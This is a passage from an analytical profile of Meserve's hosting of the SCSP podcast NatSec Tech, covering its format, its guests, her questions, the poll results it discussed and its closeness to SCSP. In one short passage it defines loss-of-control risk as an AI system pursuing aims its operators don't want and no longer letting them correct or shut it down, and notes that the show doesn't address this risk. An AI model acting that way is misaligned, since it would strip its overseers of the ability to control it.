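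Her first guest was Thornberry, who had nominated Schmidt to the commission and now advised SCSP. They discussed how to connect large questions of national security to the American people, which was probably also what SCSP had hired her to do.

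## Hosting NatSec Tech: format, guests and the treatment of AI

### A half-hour interview every two weeks

Meserve's conversation with Thornberry ran for 26 minutes. In most of the hundred or so episodes since then, she has also talked to one guest, or sometimes two, for 20 to 35 minutes. The 16 episodes from October 2025 to May 2026 average half an hour, and 12 of them have a single guest. The shortest is 18 minutes with Pete Newell, an Army veteran who runs a defence innovation company, and the longest is 36 minutes with Keith Strier of the chip maker AMD.

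The Special Competitive Studies Project promises an episode on the first and third Wednesday of each month. The hundredth came out on 15 April 2026, so the average since January 2023 is one every 12 days, more frequent than promised because the project sometimes releases extra episodes in quick succession. In the autumn of 2023, it released three within eight days to accompany its new report on generative AI. Each lasted between 8 and 12 minutes.

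SCSP moved the show from audio to video with the hundredth episode. It had tried video before, in a series of five weekly interviews in November and December 2023. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, was the first guest in that series, and Alex Younger, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, was the fourth.

She also records at conferences. At least four episodes in a row came from the AI+ Expo run by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), according to SCSP's *Jaap van Etten on Rethinking Tech Policy in the U.S.-China Competition*. She recorded another at the Munich Security Conference in 2026 and two more at an AI+ Education Summit, which, judging by its name, is probably also an SCSP event.

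It is unclear whether Meserve still hosts the show. In mid-June 2026, the latest episode in SCSP's feed was number 102, the interview with Newell, dated 13 May. At the usual pace, two more would have come out by then. SCSP may have taken a summer break, and there is no sign of a new host.

### From cryptocurrency to satellites

SCSP originally said the podcast would cover AI in schools, export controls and "synthetic labor", meaning work that machines do in place of people. The subjects soon became more varied. Within six months in 2023 and 2024, Meserve discussed cryptocurrency with Bernard Leong, technology in Africa with Bulelani Jili, and the fight against autocracy with the Venezuelan opposition politician Leopoldo López.

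Military technology comes up often. Newell called today's drones "IEDs that fly", comparing them to the homemade bombs that killed many American soldiers in Iraq. Jay Raymond, the first head of the US Space Force, said the number of active satellites had risen from 1,500 in 2019 to nearly 13,000. He said the service uses AI to manage the congestion and to track foreign satellites that manoeuvre in orbit.

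The podcast has covered education from the beginning. In April 2026 Sal Khan, the founder of the teaching website Khan Academy, told Meserve how he hopes to solve the "two-sigma" problem with AI. The name comes from a 1984 article by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported that pupils with their own tutor scored two standard deviations above pupils in an ordinary class, enough to put an average tutored pupil ahead of about 98% of the class. Later studies of tutoring have mostly found much smaller gains, so an obvious question for Khan was how large a benefit he expected.

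A few episodes are close to Meserve's old beat. In October 2025 Sarah Miller, who teaches emergency management, discussed using AI to predict a storm's course, screen emergency calls and assess damage. A year earlier Meserve interviewed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, about cyberattacks and election interference, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Paul Nakasone on the Impacts of Cyber Attacks on National Security* (2024).

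### Her questions

SCSP's feed describes each episode in a few sentences, rarely mentions what Meserve asked, and has no transcripts. The podcast directory Rephonic lists five of her questions on its page for the Special Competitive Studies Project podcast. Software seems to have extracted them, so the wording may not be exact.

Two of the five questions are nearly identical. Meserve asked Steve Bowsher, "So why do we need an In-Q-Tel?" and asked Andrew King why we need an organisation like Future Union. Bowsher runs In-Q-Tel, which finds and funds commercial technology for US government customers. King's group warns that American investors are helping to pay for Chinese innovation. The question is good for listeners who have never heard of either organisation, but it is also easy, since any chief executive has an answer ready. Bowsher answered that the government's procurement system suits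 a small number of trusted contractors and makes it hard to buy from lots of start-ups.

She then asked Bowsher a harder question about what proportion of companies In-Q-Tel rejects because of certain concerns. He didn't give a proportion, but said it had probably gone down over the years because companies understood the market better. Her yes-or-no question to Robert Jamison about Aurora had been harder to sidestep. The extract from the Bowsher interview ends with his reply, so it is unclear whether she asked again.

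Meserve also asked King whether part of his mission was to educate start-ups about the risks of Chinese investment. He said it was, but that start-ups often needed cash too badly to care. The question presupposes that the investment is risky, which is King's position. Interviewers often use a guest's premise to move the conversation along, so the question is weak evidence of what Meserve thinks.

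### AI in schools and the EU's AI Act

Meserve's first episode about AI was the second of the series, on 18 January 2023. The guests were Lynne Parker, who had led the White House office coordinating national AI policy, and David Danks, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego. They spent 32 minutes on what AI is, how schools use it and how governments might oversee it, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Lynne Parker and David Danks on AI* (2023).

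OpenAI had released ChatGPT seven weeks earlier, and schools were deciding whether to ban it. It therefore made sense to start by explaining what AI is, particularly for a podcast meant to reach people outside the field. SCSP's description includes no specific claims from either guest and no mention of disagreement, so it is unclear what they wanted from governments or whether Meserve questioned it.

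Dragoș Tudorache was a more unusual guest for SCSP. He was a Romanian member of the European Parliament and one of its two lead negotiators on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on uses it classes as high-risk, and adds rules for companies that make general-purpose models. SCSP's chief executive preferred to leave most regulation to existing agencies, so the interview gave listeners a chance to hear the case for a different approach.

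The episode came out on 13 December 2023, a few days after the Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed on the AI Act. It was the last of the five weekly video interviews, so Meserve may have recorded it before the deal, when parts of the law were still in dispute. Tudorache's appearance is some evidence of the show's openness. SCSP described the episode only as a conversation with him on the act, so it is unclear from the description whether Meserve asked about the cost to European companies or about what the law would fail to prevent.

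### The Gallup poll

In the episode of 1 October 2025, the two guests discussed a poll that Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) had carried out together, according to SCSP's *Justin Lall and Rama Elluru on Public Opinion of AI*. Lall worked for Gallup, a polling company, and Elluru was SCSP's senior director for governance and intellectual property.

Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reported that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% wanted it to put speed first. Their *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* found that 87% of Americans thought AI attacks by foreign governments were at least somewhat likely.

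These results are awkward for SCSP, which wants America to stay ahead of China. The public evidently shares its fear of foreign AI, yet when Gallup made people choose, they overwhelmingly preferred rules to speed. SCSP could reply that this is a false choice, since a country might have good rules and still stay ahead. Someone should have asked Elluru about this, and perhaps Meserve did.

The only question available from this interview is "Did you get any insight into why that gap exists?", and the extract doesn't identify the gap. The reply was that there is no clear consensus on how to govern AI, which leaves Americans distrustful and uncertain. It was a good question because it asked for an explanation after a series of percentages. The answer is much less certain than the percentages, because a poll can measure distrust, but showing that a lack of consensus on governance caused it would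 take other evidence.

The survey question also combined AI safety with data security. People who fear that a company will leak their medical records would give the same answer as people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, so the 80% figure can't show how many Americans hold either fear. An independent pollster might have raised this, but both guests came from the organisations responsible for the survey. The organisations' follow-up study, Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), found that Americans' use of AI and their self-reported knowledge of it had increased significantly.

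### Dimitri Kusnezov on AI, nuclear and biological risk

The episode most directly about catastrophe came out on 4 December 2025. Its guest, Dimitri Kusnezov, leads FutureSafe, a programme on AI and emerging technology at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters. NTI's *Announcing FutureSafe* justifies the programme on the grounds that technologies such as AI, biotechnology and robotics can expand and combine, with unintended consequences for nuclear and biological security.

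On the podcast, Kusnezov argued that sophisticated threats have become easier to create because AI and gene editing are now widely available and can be used together. A small group might therefore attempt something that once needed a government laboratory. His programme uses the same technologies to warn of risks in real time and find ways to reduce them. According to SCSP's summary, he concluded that "fighting technology with technology is the only path forward."

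The word "only" is hard to defend. Treaties, inspections and controls on uranium and plutonium have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades. Companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying it and what the sequence does. Kusnezov could answer that software is much easier to copy than uranium and much harder for inspectors to find. This is a good reason to build better warning systems, but it doesn't make the older methods useless.

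Meserve had covered nuclear detection at CNN, so she was well prepared to object, but SCSP's summary mentions no objection from her. The episode's title is upbeat for its subject, referring to "Opportunities" where AI meets nuclear and biological security.

### The Delhi summit

On 4 March 2026 Meserve discussed the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi with Elluru, by then a senior adviser to SCSP, and Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity. Both had attended the summit. According to SCSP's summary of their account, attention had shifted from "Western-centric safety concerns" to the use of AI by whole populations in the Global South.

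The first summit in this series, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, was about safety, so the subject had changed. A reasonable argument for the change is that where many people have no doctor nearby, a government has more to gain from AI that gives decent medical advice, and delay does more harm.

But calling the safety concerns Western-centric suggests that they matter less elsewhere, which is doubtful. If a very capable AI system went badly wrong, or helped someone make a biological weapon, people in India would be in as much danger as people in California. When hundreds of millions of people rely on the same system, its mistakes affect all of them. The topics governments choose to discuss at a summit also have little bearing on how large the risks are.

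The phrase and the description of India as an emerging "global AI superpower" may have come from whoever wrote SCSP's summary, so it would be unfair to attribute them to Meserve. It is unclear from the summary whether she asked her guests what had happened to the work on safety.

### Which risks the show covers

NatSec Tech often covers the misuse of AI by criminals and hostile states. In November 2025, Meserve discussed deepfakes with Amber Jaycocks of the business data company Dun & Bradstreet and Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, which sells tools for verifying images. They described how fraudsters use AI-generated pictures against businesses and recommended cryptographic verification, in which a camera or program attaches a digital signature to a picture when it is made. Any later change to the file invalidates the signature. The signature can show that a picture is unaltered, but most pictures,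 including many genuine ones, don't have one.

Competition with China comes up even more often. Besides King's warning about investment, Meserve has done episodes on Chinese companies' links with the military, on American and Chinese progress in six everyday technologies, and on technological rivalry in general.

She has also covered jobs, especially in 2026. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told her that AI would bring a change significantly larger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Two weeks later Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, discussed retraining workers and getting employers to take part. They wanted states to become "AI-ready" instead of trying to restrict the technology. If Brynjolfsson is right about the speed, retraining programmes may not be able to keep up.

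Loss of human control is a different kind of risk because it doesn't have to involve a criminal or foreign government. An AI system pursues aims its operators don't want, and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. None of the 37 episode descriptions in SCSP's feed and an older listing mentions this risk. They cover 20 episodes from October 2023 to May 2024 and the 17 most recent.

Two episodes in early 2024 come closest to the subject of losing control of machines. In one, researchers from SCSP and RUSI, a British defence institute, discussed how people and machines can work together. In the other, Clint Hinote and Mick Ryan discussed uncrewed weapons. Both subjects involve deciding how much to hand over to a machine, which assumes that the people in charge can still take the decision back.

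Guests may well have mentioned loss of control, since a half-hour conversation covers more than a two-sentence description can. Parker, Danks and Tudorache are likely candidates because all three worked on AI governance. But if loss of control had been the main subject of an episode, SCSP would presumably have mentioned it in the description. The descriptions suggest that the show treats AI mainly as a powerful tool that the wrong people might use or that China might develop first.

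Meserve's own opinion of AI doesn't appear in any of these descriptions or in the five extracts. This is normal for an interviewer with her training, and the recordings may contain remarks about AI that SCSP didn't summarise.

### Independence from SCSP

SCSP owns the podcast, and the podcast's feed lists a press office address as the contact. SCSP staff are also regular guests, appearing in at least five of the 20 episodes from October 2023 to May 2024. These include two with Chip Usher on AI in intelligence work and one with Ylber Bajraktari (not Ylli, the chief executive) on war games. In the short episodes about SCSP's report, Meserve was in effect helping her employer publicise it.

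This has become less common. Only two of the 17 most recent episodes had a guest from SCSP's staff, and both times it was Elluru. But counting only staff understates the guests' connections to SCSP. Brynjolfsson was a member of SCSP's task force with Nvidia when Meserve interviewed him.

Many of the outside guests had something to sell. Strier, whose company AMD makes chips, told Meserve that AI had gone from a novelty to a matter of national sovereignty. He may be right, but AMD stands to benefit because governments that want their own AI need a lot of chips. Will Marshall, whose company Planet Labs sells satellite images, described how useful such images had been in Ukraine. These guests know their subjects very well, but Meserve would have to press them to get more than a sales pitch.

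The show includes criticism, mostly of slowness. SCSP introduced Newell's episode by asking whether the Pentagon was "just buying the wrong things faster". Steve Blank of Stanford discussed how to reform military procurement, and André Loesekrug-Pietri, who runs a European technology initiative, complained of "innovation theater", in which organisations talk about innovation without changing how they work. This fits SCSP's view that America and its allies need to move faster. No guest in the 37 descriptions argues that AI companies should slow down.

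The guests come from many countries and professions, but on the question that matters most to SCSP they seem to lean toward the same view. Tough questions would only partly make up for that. It isn't clear who chooses the guests. If Meserve does, her choices are some evidence of what she thinks is important about AI, but if SCSP's staff do, the guest list is much stronger evidence about SCSP than about her.
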